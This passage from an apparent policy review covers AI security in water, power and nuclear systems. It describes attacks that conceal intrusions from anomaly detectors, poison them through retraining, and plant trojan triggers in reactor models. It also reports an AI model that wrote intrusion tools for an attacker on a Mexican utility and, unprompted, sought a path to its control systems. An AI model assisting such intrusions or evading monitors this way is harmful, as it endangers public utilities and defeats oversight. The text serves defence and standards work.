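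Multiplying probabilities that different laboratories measured separately can give a badly wrong result, because the steps are not independent. Engineers usually know how often a float switch sticks through wear, but they know much less about how often it fails when an intruder is already inside and wants it to fail. If the plant instead uses a software shutdown that the intruder can turn off in one case out of five, the probability that the shutdown fails rises from 0.05 to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. The annual probability rises to 0.0048, nearly five times the original figure.

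The 2024 bill's threshold seems to depend only on consequences, which simplifies the problem. Once an attacker has altered the output, the first two terms become 1, leaving 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A testbed can measure both remaining terms, but not how often attacks will occur.

### When many utilities share one model

Suppose 100 utilities each have a 0.001 chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a year regardless of how the failures are related. But the chance of several at once depends heavily on that relation, as three versions of this example show.

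| How the 100 utilities are linked | At least one failure | Three or more | Ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fails independently | 0.095 | 0.00015 | Practically zero |
| One shared model, but separate operators and interlocks | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.000002 |
| All fail together or not at all | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The first row is a standard binomial calculation. In the last row, a single event with probability 0.001 takes down all 100 utilities, so three or more utilities are about seven times as likely to fail together as in the first row.

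The middle row is probably closest to how a hosted model would fail. One intruder breaks into the supplier and alters everyone's output, with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Each utility then has its own 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 chance of acting on the bad output and having its protection fail. In a year when the supplier is compromised, two of the 100 utilities fail on average, and three or more fail about a third of the time. Three or more failures are about 16 times as likely as in the last row, because there the protection usually holds everywhere at once, whereas among 100 separate switches a few are likely to be stuck. But separate switches also make a very wide failure extremely unlikely, so a government that fears a national outage has good reason to insist that utilities sharing a model do not also share their protection.

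A record with no incidents is also weak evidence of safety when failures are shared. In the last row, the chance of ten years without an incident is 99%, compared with about 37% if failures are independent.

No one appears to have documented a failure of this kind in an AI model that several utilities share. The nearest evidence is about equipment. In *Securing the Modern Grid*, Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues (2025) point out that battery manufacturers also supply solar and wind components built on shared platforms, so one compromise can affect several types of infrastructure. A shared forecasting model would create the same kind of dependence, though it is unclear how strong it would be.

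### Attacks that damaged equipment without AI

It is well established that digital commands can cause physical damage. In 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a large diesel generator in a test called Aurora. The damage came from the timing of otherwise ordinary commands, which opened the generator's circuit breakers and closed them again when the generator had fallen out of step with the grid. Each reconnection wrenched the rotor back into step, until the generator shook apart and began to smoke.

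Stuxnet, a malicious program aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, showed that this kind of harm could happen outside a laboratory. Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book about Stuxnet, explained to Congress how it worked. The first version spent 30 days on a PLC recording normal readings from the centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate uranium. It then closed the exit valves on some of them for two hours, or until the pressure reached five times normal. Meanwhile, it showed engineers the recorded readings and disabled the safety system meant to shut the machines down. A later version raised the drive frequency from 1,064 to 1,400 hertz for 15 minutes and, 13 days later, cut it to 2 hertz for 50 minutes. Stuxnet reportedly destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, according to *Fully Operational* (2026), the House Committee on Homeland Security's printed record of the hearing.

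In the attack Zetter describes, an AI anomaly detector that took its data from the same PLC would have received the recording and found nothing unusual. The attackers had also built a testbed, a makeshift set of centrifuges with the same materials and design as Iran's, and tried the attack on it first.

The attacks on Ukraine's grid cut service on a larger scale but did little lasting damage. In 2015, intruders took 60 substations offline by typing commands in real time, leaving about 250,000 customers without electricity for a few hours in winter. In 2016, a program known as Industroyer or Crash Override caused only a brief outage in parts of Kyiv. Zetter considers the second attack more advanced because the program could have opened breakers and adapted to its surroundings without a human operator.

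In 2017, attackers targeted the safety system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with Triton, a program designed to disable it, presumably to prepare for a second attack that would create a dangerous condition. A flaw in the code made the safety system shut down the plant, which alerted the engineers, and no second attack followed.

These attackers reached the equipment and commanded it. None needed AI, and none had to fool a model or persuade an operator to accept its advice. The precedents are therefore strong evidence that malicious commands can cause damage and that protection can fail under attack, but they provide no values for the two middle terms, the ones AI adds.

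### AI in real attacks on utilities

There are few first-hand accounts of attacks on utilities that involved AI. Two, from 2025 and 2026, come from investigators or agencies that examined the evidence. In both, the attacker used AI as a tool, and neither account includes physical damage.

Dragos investigated an intrusion that lasted from December 2025 to February 2026 at a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, the company's analysts examined 350 artefacts, mostly AI-written malicious scripts. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process stolen data. Claude also read suppliers' manuals for the utility's control software and compiled lists of default and known passwords to try against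 it.

The attacker seems to have had no earlier interest in industrial equipment. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude, without being directed to it, identified a gateway to the operational systems as a potentially critical target and looked for ways to reach it from the office network. The attempt failed. Dragos found no new industrial attack technique and no evidence that the attacker had compromised operational systems. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, so its warnings deserve some caution. OpenAI confirmed part of the story, saying that someone had used its GPT-4.1 model to analyse and summarise material from compromised systems in the wider campaign against Mexican government agencies, and that it had banned the accounts.

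The other account comes from the US government. In August 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and four other agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against Siemens S7 controllers in the United States. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* adds that the scripts can read and write a controller's memory, settings and program. The agencies believe that the attackers are studying targets and refining their methods for later disruption. They list possible consequences including equipment damage, safety incidents and "cascading impacts across interconnected systems" (quoted in Greig (2026), *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*), but they did not attribute any such event to the scripts.

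The attacks on American water systems in July 2026 had physical effects, but the published accounts do not describe AI playing a part in them. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) uses the type of controller involved to link the attacks to the warning that came soon afterwards. At around the same time, hackers reportedly forced a British power plant to close for four days. The published accounts do not describe AI playing a part in that attack either, and the type of plant is still unknown.

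The most direct evidence for the chain would be a case in which an AI model used as a component in a working utility gave bad advice or set bad limits. No first-hand account of such a failure seems to be public. Such failures may be rare, or they may go unreported, since a utility gains little by publishing its own mistakes. Congress has passed a law on incident reporting for critical infrastructure, but in July 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Homeland Security, complained in a statement to the committee that CISA had stalled in carrying it out.

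### Why the chain usually breaks

There is a good case that the alarm is overdone, because much of the AI in plants only advises people. An operator who knows that the tower needs 2 metres of water by morning will reject a recommended limit of 0.2 metres. If an inattentive operator accepts it, interlocks and engineering limits that do not depend on the model still protect the plant. For example, a tank built to withstand the pump's full pressure will not burst because of a wrong forecast.

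Manual operation has also worked in practice. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota over two days in late July 2026. Most of the affected utilities switched to manual procedures and kept the water flowing. Braham lost its well and treatment plant until operators restored service, but officials there and in other affected Minnesota communities said the water stayed safe. Elsewhere, Sabin reports, hackers changed the water pressure in some towns and officials issued precautionary boil-water notices. Earlier incidents were just as limited. Tudor mentions a tank that overflowed in Texas in 2024 and a pump that stopped in Pennsylvania in 2023 without cutting off customers' water.

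Attackers also tend to lack the knowledge to damage the plants they break into. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) makes this argument with two cases. ZionSiphon, a program aimed at Israeli water plants, was supposed to raise chlorine levels and water pressure. Its author finished the part that spreads by USB stick but not the part that would work the valves, and a logic error makes the program delete itself anyway. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder switched refrigeration valves to manual and held them open, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and wrecked them. Sending the command was easy, but few attackers would know which valves to open or that the compressors would not survive it. Kaspersky's researchers, whose quarterly review included the food plant, called many modern attempts on industrial systems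 "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

Many utilities lack basic protections, so these arguments are a better explanation than good security for the small number of disasters so far. They support low values for the later terms of the product, at least for plants with trained staff and independent safety equipment. How long the values stay low depends on choices utilities are making now.

### When the defences weaken

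Limiting the model to advice stops being a safeguard once people accept the advice out of habit, or once the company lets the model write directly to the PLC. If the PLC accepts every limit it receives, the third term rises from 0.4 to 1 and the annual probability rises modestly, from 0.001 to 0.0025. The larger danger is that the company also removes the independent switch because the model has worked well for years.

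Interlocks weaken when they run on the same controllers and networks as everything else, and Stuxnet and Triton both exploited this. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Advisory on AI-Generated Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, US agencies reported in April 2026 that Iran-affiliated attackers had changed controllers' project files and the data shown on operators' screens. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that CISA had also confirmed cases in which attackers disabled safety shutdowns while the displays still looked normal. His account is second-hand, but if it is right, attackers have repeated Stuxnet's central trick on ordinary utilities. The trick would not work on a float switch with its own wire to the motor.

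Manual operation depends on having enough people who remember how to do it. In 2021, attackers used a leaked password for a disused account to get into Colonial Pipeline's office network and infect it with ransomware. Nothing in the company's 5,500-mile fuel pipeline had broken, but the company shut it down for fear that the ransomware would spread to the controls. According to Zetter, the company could run the pipeline by hand only on a small scale, such as when one section failed. The pipeline supplied 45% of the East Coast's fuel and stayed shut for nearly a week. Panic buying then did much of the damage.

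Some newer systems cannot fall back on manual control. A virtual power plant, for example, is software that coordinates many separate batteries and other devices so that they act like one power station, and no crew could operate thousands of home batteries by hand. Krejsa thinks that such systems may nevertheless be easier to secure, because they can use established methods of checking software, and that a more distributed grid could isolate a disturbance before it spreads. Both points seem right, but when suppliers can update software quickly, one bad update can reach every battery.

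Attackers' unfamiliarity with specialised equipment may be the defence that AI weakens fastest. Experts told Sabin that AI has not fundamentally changed how hackers break in, but has cut the time and expertise they need to understand this equipment. An attacker who once had to buy a controller or study its manual can now ask a model to explain it, as the Monterrey attacker did. General manuals do not show which valve will wreck a particular plant's compressors, but a supplier's private files might. In August 2026, attackers leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, a supplier to water utilities. Calderone said that such material includes system designs and the configurations of individual customers. He warned that attackers could give these documents to an AI model and have it write tools for one supplier's equipment, though he did not claim that anyone had done so.

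## What have experiments on physical testbeds shown about AI that detects attacks?

The easier AI makes it for intruders to understand a plant, the more its operator depends on noticing them in time. Anomaly detectors are meant to help with this, and much of the published evidence on their performance comes from a miniature waterworks in Singapore built for testing attacks.

### The Singapore plant and its alternatives

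The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is a small working plant that purifies water in six stages, each controlled by a PLC. Its sensors include flow meters, level meters and conductivity analysers. Its actuators, the devices the PLCs switch or move, are water pumps, chemical dosing pumps and inflow valves. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai's *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* uses a dataset of 51 signals from the plant, each recorded once a second over seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks. Each attack had a physical aim. One made a tank's reported level climb by 1 millimetre a second, which could lead the PLC to let the tank run empty and damage a pump.

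*A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (Alqahtani and Hammoudeh, 2026) describes SWaT as one of the most widely used datasets for evaluating attack detection. The survey also covers the Water Distribution testbed (WADI), a larger system at the same university for studying how the effects of an attack spread from one part of a network to the next. The HAI testbed connects real industrial hardware to a simulated process, a setup known as hardware-in-the-loop. Its developers have released several datasets, adding signals and attack types over time, and have run a competition for AI detectors.

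The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that engineers first used to test methods of process control. Researchers can attack it without breaking anything, but it omits anything its programmers did not model, such as a sticking valve or a late message.

A physical plant has no such gaps, but few laboratories can build one. *ICS-SimLab* (Brown, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes SWaT as highly realistic but so sophisticated that it is impractical for others to replicate. Researchers elsewhere often work from its recordings instead. They can use these to test whether a detector would have raised an alarm, but not to find out how the plant would have responded to an unrecorded attack.

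### How a reconstruction-based detector works

Many of the experiments concern reconstruction-based detectors, which learn only from normal operation, so training them doesn't require damaging a plant to collect examples of attacks. The usual model is an autoencoder, which normally compresses the readings and then rebuilds them. Because of the compression, it can't copy each reading separately and has to learn how the readings depend on one another.

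Once trained, the detector repeats the same steps with each new set of readings. It rebuilds the readings, subtracts its version from the reported one to get the residuals, and combines the residuals into one error. It averages that error over a short window, so that a brief flicker does not set off an alarm, and compares the average with a threshold. In the version that Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, set out to defeat, the calculation is

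$$\varepsilon_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x_{i,t}-\hat{x}_{i,t}\big)^2,\qquad \text{alarm if}\quad \frac{1}{W}\sum_{k=t-W+1}^{t}\varepsilon_k>\theta$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is the reading of signal $i$ at time $t$, $\hat{x}_{i,t}$ is the rebuilt value, $n$ is the number of signals, $W$ is the window length and $\theta$ is the threshold. The detector's developers set $\theta$ at the 99.5th percentile of the error on normal data.

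For example, the water company's pump could have four signals, each scaled from 0 to 1: level, inflow, outflow and the pump's switch. The pump is off and the town is drawing water, but a false reading puts the level at 0.6. The autoencoder uses the other signals to rebuild the level as 0.4. If it rebuilds the rest perfectly, the error is 0.2² / 4 = 0.01. The alarm sounds once the false reading has lasted long enough to raise the average error above a threshold of 0.004.

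In a plant with 82 signals, the same false reading would give an error of only 0.2² / 82, or about 0.0005, because averaging over signals shrinks the error from an attack on a single sensor. Kravchik and colleagues used a detector that avoids this by taking the largest residual at each moment. It raises an alarm only if this residual stays above the threshold throughout the window.

The averaging detector made many errors even before anyone tried to fool it. Erba and colleagues ran it on 82 signals from WADI, recorded over 14 normal days and two days with 15 attacks. Its recall, the share of attack seconds it flagged, was 0.68. Its precision, the share of flagged seconds that belonged to an attack, was 0.77. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Here the F1 score is about 0.72.

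The detector also classified 97% of all seconds correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right about 94% of the time. This is because attacks make up 5.77% of WADI's test recording, according to *Beyond Sharing* (2023). The actual detector wrongly flagged about 1% of normal seconds, or some 14 minutes a day.

### Hiding an attack as it happens

Erba and colleagues assumed an intruder who is already disrupting the water system and wants the detector to miss the attack. The intruder intercepts readings between the PLCs and the control room and changes them before they reach the detector. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the false values.

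- In a replay attack, the intruder records normal readings and plays them back later, as Stuxnet did.
- An intruder who knows the detector's exact workings can use an iterative attack. The intruder finds the signal with the largest residual, tries other values from its normal range, keeps any that lower the error, and repeats until the error falls below the threshold.
- An intruder who knows only that the plant uses a detector of this general kind can use a learned attack. The intruder eavesdrops on normal traffic, trains a separate autoencoder on it, and passes the abnormal readings through this model, which makes them look more normal.

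The table gives the detector's recall on WADI, which was 0.68 without concealment.

| What the intruder can read and change | Replay | Iterative | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and changes all 82 signals | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Reads all signals, changes those of one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Reads and changes only the signals of one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

The last row matters most to a utility with scattered pumping stations, where an intruder may get into only one. Such an intruder cut recall by a third even without knowing the detector. An intruder who knew the detector reduced recall to 0.12 by controlling only four of the 82 sensors.

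Replay can work badly for an intruder with limited access because the replayed readings no longer match the genuine ones. In BATADAL, a simulated water network from a competition in 2016 and 2017, replaying part of the data made the detector catch more of the attack until the intruder controlled about 40 of the 43 signals. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless an intruder controls 95% of the signals, but that figure describes only BATADAL. In their own WADI results, replaying as few as three well-chosen signals lowered recall.

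Some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance. The learned attack cut recall to 0.31 when it had all the normal WADI data to learn from, and to 0.24 when it had only 5% of that data, about 16 hours. Eavesdropping on less data is unlikely to make an attack more effective.

The researchers then tried the attacks on the WADI plant itself. They trained the detector on 15 hours of readings from 62 sensors. In seven hours without attacks, it gave two false alarms of ten minutes each. They then manipulated the plant's actuators in five ways, for between one and 22 minutes at a time. The detector caught four of the five manipulations, but none when the researchers also falsified the readings with either of the two new methods. The learned attack could keep up with the sensors, which reported every ten seconds, because it needed only about 5 milliseconds to produce each set of false readings.

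The live test included only five manipulations, and the intruder could change every reading. However, it counted whole attacks, which adds information that the recordings could not provide. A recall of 0.12 means that the detector flagged 12% of the attack seconds. That might be enough to alert an operator to every attack, or the flagged seconds might all come from two or three attacks.

### Training a detector to ignore an attack

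Kravchik and colleagues studied a harder task, in which the attacker controls one sensor and its false reading goes to both the PLC and the detector. The reading must be wrong enough to make the PLC cause damage but normal enough to pass the detector. Earlier work suggested that this is very hard to achieve by evasion alone. The attacker therefore first shifts what the detector treats as normal, which is possible because engineers retrain it on recent readings.

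In the simpler of the two methods, the attacker starts with a normal sequence of readings and moves it halfway towards the sequence needed for the real attack. If this would set off an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller step. Otherwise, the false readings enter the training data, the detector retrains, and the attacker takes the next step from there. The other method calculates each step by working backwards through the training process to find the change that would help the attacker most. On SWaT, the simpler method did at least as well as the other.

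The researchers tested seven SWaT attacks that falsify the level of a tank. Against a detector that modelled two readings at a time, the simple method succeeded with all seven, and four needed only one poisoned sequence. Against a detector that modelled 30 at a time, six still succeeded but needed between 5 and 39 sequences. The seventh, which slowly lowers the reported level, failed when tested with a stricter alarm threshold. At the normal threshold, it succeeded with one or two sequences.

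This suggests two defences with little loss of performance, a lower threshold and longer sequences. A lower threshold leaves less room for each false step, and on SWaT the researchers could cut it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms, at least with one established way of raising alarms. Longer sequences lowered the F1 score by only a few per cent. The researchers also ran a short-sequence and a long-sequence detector side by side and counted an alarm from either. On artificial signals, this raised the number of poisoned sequences the attacker needed for the larger of two attacks from 8 or fewer to 62.

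The researchers did not run these attacks at the plant. They had no access to SWaT, and its recordings contain the false readings from the attacks but not the true readings, so they imitated the attacks by altering normal data. Their attacker also knew the detector's parameters and retraining schedule. In many of their tests, mostly on artificial signals, the attacker had to add more poisoned data than there was original training data, which would take time and give operators a chance to notice.

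*Can't Boil This Frog*, published earlier the same year, reported strong resistance to poisoning on the same dataset. Its set-up may explain part of the difference, because the training data was ten times as long as the attack and the amount of poison needed grows with the amount of clean data. Most of the attacks it covered also pushed a reading far beyond its normal maximum, which is hard to disguise as gradual drift. A supplier could therefore describe similar detectors as robust or fragile by choosing which attacks to try and how much clean data to keep.

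### Training against an artificial attacker

The natural remedy is to train the detector on attacks like these. Erba and colleagues thought this impossible for detectors that learn only from normal data, because the defender has no examples of attacks. A more recent approach uses software to generate such examples.

*Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) describes an attacker program that learns by trial and error on a simulated plant. It earns points for pushing the process away from safe values and loses points when the defender's anomaly score rises. The defender combines an autoencoder with two other models. After each round, the researchers retrain it on data that is half normal and half a mix of new attacks, slightly altered copies of them, and attacks from earlier rounds, which are included so that the defender can still catch them.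 The attacker then starts learning again against the improved defender.

On the Tennessee Eastman process, the attacking program found a two-step attack. It first raised the reactor's coolant flow over 90 minutes, gradually enough that the original detector classified the change as ordinary drift. It then changed two valve settings sharply at the same time, which caused a cascading failure in the already abnormal reactor. With the new training, the defender's F1 score on this program's attacks rose from 0.65 to 0.89. Detection took 210 seconds, whereas the original detector took more than 1,200 seconds and often missed the attack altogether.

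The defender was trained on attacks from the same program that then tested it. Malikussaid and Sutiyo accept that better scores on those attacks are partly to be expected, but say they are demonstrating a process for finding and fixing weaknesses, not a finished detector. That is a reasonable defence of the process, and the coolant attack is a good example of what it can find. However, the rise from 0.65 to 0.89 doesn't show how the defender would cope with an attacker that works differently. A better test would keep back attacks from a second program, or from human experts, until the end.

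It is also unclear how well the result carries over to real equipment. The paper's method is described as validated on both Tennessee Eastman and SWaT, but all the detection figures come from the Tennessee Eastman simulation. A program that searches a simulation for weaknesses may also find errors in the simulation, such as a reactor that fails more easily than a real one would.

### Why the published scores mislead

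Many papers on SWaT and WADI report F1 scores after a step called point adjustment. If the detector flags even one instant of an attack, the researcher counts every instant of that attack as detected.

The table shows what happens to the score when a detector flags one second of a 100-second attack and, by mistake, five seconds of normal operation.

| Scoring | Correctly flagged | Falsely flagged | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
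|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second by second | 1 | 5 | 99 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| After point adjustment | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The adjustment counts 99 seconds that the detector missed as detected. It also makes the five false alarms look trivial, because they are now compared with 100 correct detections instead of one. For an operator, five of the six alarms would still have been false.

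A detector that flags seconds at random can score very well under this rule. If it flags each second with probability $p$, its chance of flagging at least one second of an attack lasting $L$ seconds is $1-(1-p)^L$. Attacks in SWaT last about 1,500 seconds (25 minutes) on average, based on figures in *Beyond Sharing*. A detector that flags only 0.2% of seconds at random has a 95% chance of hitting an attack that long at least once and getting credit for detecting all of it.

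Experiments have confirmed that random detectors can get high adjusted F1 scores. In *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), a random detector reached an adjusted F1 of 0.96 on WADI while flagging 0.17% of time points. It beat the best real detector in the study on both WADI and SWaT. Kim and colleagues found in 2022 that random scores had the highest adjusted F1 on most benchmark datasets but the worst unadjusted F1, according to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024).

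*Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends the adjustment on the ground that a plant's operators care whether the detector caught an anomaly, not how many times the score crossed the threshold. That is true, and the plain F1 of 0.02 understates the value of a detector whose single alarm would have sent an engineer to investigate. But the adjustment is wrong to give credit for whole attacks while counting false alarms by the second.

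Researchers have proposed several fixes. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite score for cases where one warning during an attack is enough. It measures recall over attacks and precision over seconds, so the example detector gets a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.17 and a combined score of 0.29. A second fix gives credit only if the alarm comes within a set time of the attack's start. A third, used in *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023), credits the whole attack only if the detector flags at least K% of it. With K at 20, the example detector would have to flag 20 seconds of the attack to get that credit. The time limit seems the most useful for a plant, because an alarm in the 99th second is little help if the tank overflowed in the 60th.

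Researchers can still game some of the replacement metrics by running a test many times and publishing the best result. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the replacements on six benchmarks, though not on SWaT or WADI. In a single run, random detectors rarely scored close to good ones under any of the new metrics. But when Lyu kept the best of several random attempts, some metrics failed quickly. By Lyu's criterion, one that rewards alarms close in time to an attack was open to gaming after three attempts. The K% rule and metrics built on precision and recall held up in almost all cases.

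The choice of alarm threshold can also raise a detector's reported score. *Beyond Sharing* tries every possible threshold and reports the one with the highest F1 after point adjustment. This shows how well a detector could do with perfect tuning, but an operator has to choose the threshold before an attack.

Even scores on the same dataset may not be comparable. Erba and colleagues used 82 signals from WADI, *Beyond Sharing* used 123, and *Position* (2024) counts 127 in the complete set. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh conclude that the field has no standard way to evaluate these systems, because researchers choose their own data, attacks and metrics for each study.

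### What a standard could use

The case against point adjustment is the safest finding to build on, because it is based on arithmetic and applies to any plant. A test method could ban the adjustment now. It could also require suppliers to fix the threshold in advance, report every run, and publish a random detector's score beside their own.

The concealment experiments also support testing detectors against hidden attacks. Hiding an attack reduced detection on a simulated network, on a real plant's recordings, and in the live trial. On the simulated network, the learned attack also worked against two other types of neural network. A test method could therefore require a laboratory to run each attack twice, with and without concealment, and to state which signals the attacker could read and change. The experiments don't support setting a pass mark, because the fall from 0.68 to 0.12 was measured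 with one detector on WADI, and a newer detector might do much better or worse.

A standard could include a test for poisoning in a similar way. A laboratory would feed a detector slowly drifting false readings through several rounds of retraining, then check whether it still caught the attack. The numbers of poisoned sequences and the threshold of 0.05 come from altered SWaT recordings, so a standard should not adopt them. The test still needs a trial on a physical plant, which Kravchik and colleagues called the natural next stage.

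Operators would have to supply some of the numbers, such as the longest acceptable alarm delay, which depends on how fast a particular tank fills, and the number of false alarms control room staff can tolerate, which depends on who is on shift.

The attacks in the public datasets are also narrower than real ones. Most cover isolated techniques or short periods, according to *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (Pramadi, Spyridopoulos and Kumar, 2026), whereas a serious intruder may spend months moving from the office network to the controllers. Even if it scores well on SWaT, a detector that monitors only water levels and flows can't detect the intrusion until it affects the process.

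Brown and colleagues think a detector that works well on one type of industrial system will very probably fail on a different type. A detector can also stop working at a single site over time. Kravchik and colleagues cite an experiment with two datasets recorded at different times on one testbed. The plant's behavior had changed so much between recordings that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data. A water company that buys a detector because of its SWaT score would need to test it again on its own equipment, and once more after the pumps have aged.

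## What do the US energy laboratories' AI testbeds measure?

In 2026, the US Department of Energy launched two platforms that let utilities test their own models instead of relying on a score from another plant. The department's cybersecurity office developed both with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Mjölnir, launched in April, attacks models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. Stormbreaker followed in July and tests language models and AI agents in power systems and operational technology.

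The Department of Energy also uses the word "testbed" in a different sense. Its *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes dedicated AI testbeds at seven national laboratories. Many of these testbeds are experimental computers for comparing chips. Some teams also use them to red-team AI models, which means attacking the models to find weaknesses. The testbed supplies computing power and a secure place for sensitive data, but the team must design the attacks and decide how to score them.

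### What Mjölnir reports about a model

According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), Mjölnir attacks an uploaded model to measure how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something has failed or an attacker has compromised it. When it compares models, the results also show which is the most robust "and by what margin".

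For the water company's forecasting model, unsafe behaviour might be measured as the share of altered inputs that make it propose a limit above the tower's overflow height. Data exposure might be measured as the success rate of membership inference, and performance under compromise as the forecast error after the weather service goes down. These measures have different units, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. A company choosing between a model that leaks less data and one that is more resistant to altered inputs must therefore decide for itself which matters more.

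The department did not list Mjölnir's attacks or metrics in its announcement, and no results or technical report for either platform appear to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model that scores well withstood strong attacks or faced only weak ones. They also can't tell whether the tests cover poisoning, which happens before anyone uploads the model.

Mjölnir's tests most directly address the second of the four steps from an intrusion to an outage, whether an attacker can alter the model's output. The Department of Energy says the platform also helps users understand the effects of attacks on energy applications, but doesn't explain how the platform determines those effects. An uploaded model doesn't include the operator who might reject its advice or the float switch that might start the pump regardless of that advice.

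Dioptra, an older tool that NIST released in July 2024, is free, open-source software for measuring how certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. It is not specific to energy. A utility can run Dioptra itself without sending its model to another organisation, which is useful when a trained model can reveal some of its training data. A shared platform such as Mjölnir, by contrast, makes it easier to put every supplier's model through the same tests, provided the users choose the same settings.

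### Changing the readings of a simulated reactor

Idaho National Laboratory has published the kind of detail missing for Mjölnir. Its researchers and university partners attacked machine learning models for nuclear plants. Designers of some small reactors want to run them remotely or autonomously, which would require software that recognises the plant's state.

*Complete Evaluation on Advanced Reactor Machine Learning Subversion Attacks* (Spirito, Kerby and colleagues, 2023) used data from two reactor simulators. The Generic Pressurized Water Reactor simulator supplied more than 110,000 data points, each with 27 readings such as pressures, temperatures and generator power. The researchers trained a neural network to classify each point as normal operation or one of 11 transients, which are departures from steady operation, such as a feedwater pump stopping unexpectedly. The other simulator,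 Asherah, supplied more than 90 readings, which a model had to classify as steady or transient.

The simplest attack on the 12-class model moves every reading a small distance in whichever direction increases the model's error:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which the error rises for each reading, and $\varepsilon$ sets how far the attack moves the reading. In the researchers' code, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, or 5% of a scale from 0 to 1. A stronger attack starts from a random point near the true readings and takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time. If a step takes a reading more than $\varepsilon$ from its true value, the attack moves it back within that limit.

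The researchers then trained two more models on equal amounts of clean and attacked data, using a different attack for each. The table shows how often each model chose the right class.

| Training data | Clean readings | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 86.98% | 58.29% | 32.03% |
| Clean and one-step attacks | 87.98% | 74.02% | 37.64% |
| Clean and many-step attacks | 87.63% | 64.58% | 38.42% |

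A margin between two defended models means little unless the report names the attack. Here, the model trained on the one-step attack leads the other by more than 9 percentage points under that attack but trails it by less than 1 under the many-step attack. If a platform ran only one of these attacks, a utility would see either a clear winner or almost no difference, depending on which one it ran.

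Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on clean readings, but the defended models also had twice as much training data. Spirito and colleagues say they used control models to rule out the extra data as the reason for the improved resistance, but they don't give the figures. Their attacker had full access to the model and could change all 27 readings. They don't mention checking that the altered pressures and temperatures were physically compatible, so the results are closer to a worst case than to what an intruder at one sensor could achieve.

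Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. If the model mistakes the loss of all coolant pumps for the loss of one, operators still know that something is wrong, but if it reports normal operation, they may do nothing. Plant operators would learn more from the share of transients that the attack disguised as normal operation and the share of normal readings that it turned into false alarms.

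In an earlier experiment, described in *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022) tested attacks prepared on a substitute model. They used their own neural network to prepare 12 altered samples, then gave them to a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a sample by comparing it with similar training examples. They report that seven samples fooled the model, two of them into giving the intended answer. The list of samples in the 2023 report shows only six that fooled it, one of them into giving the intended answer. Either count supports the claim that an attack can carry over to a different kind of model, but 12 samples are too few to estimate how often.

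In another result from 2022, researchers reported that changing the test data by about 0.12% cut a nearest-neighbour model's accuracy from around 94% to 50%. They altered at most 68 of the 503 test records, and the 50% probably refers only to those. Even if the model had got all 68 right before and wrong afterwards, its accuracy on the whole set would have fallen by less than 14 points. A test method should therefore require laboratories to state which records a percentage covers.

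### Hiding a trigger in a reactor model

The Idaho researchers also tested trojan attacks, their term for backdoors. They retrained the last two layers of a model on a mix of clean data and data that contained a trigger and was labelled with the answer the attacker wanted.

On Asherah data, one such attack raised the share of triggered samples that the model classified as steady operation from 51% to 100%, while the model's accuracy on clean data stayed at 99%.

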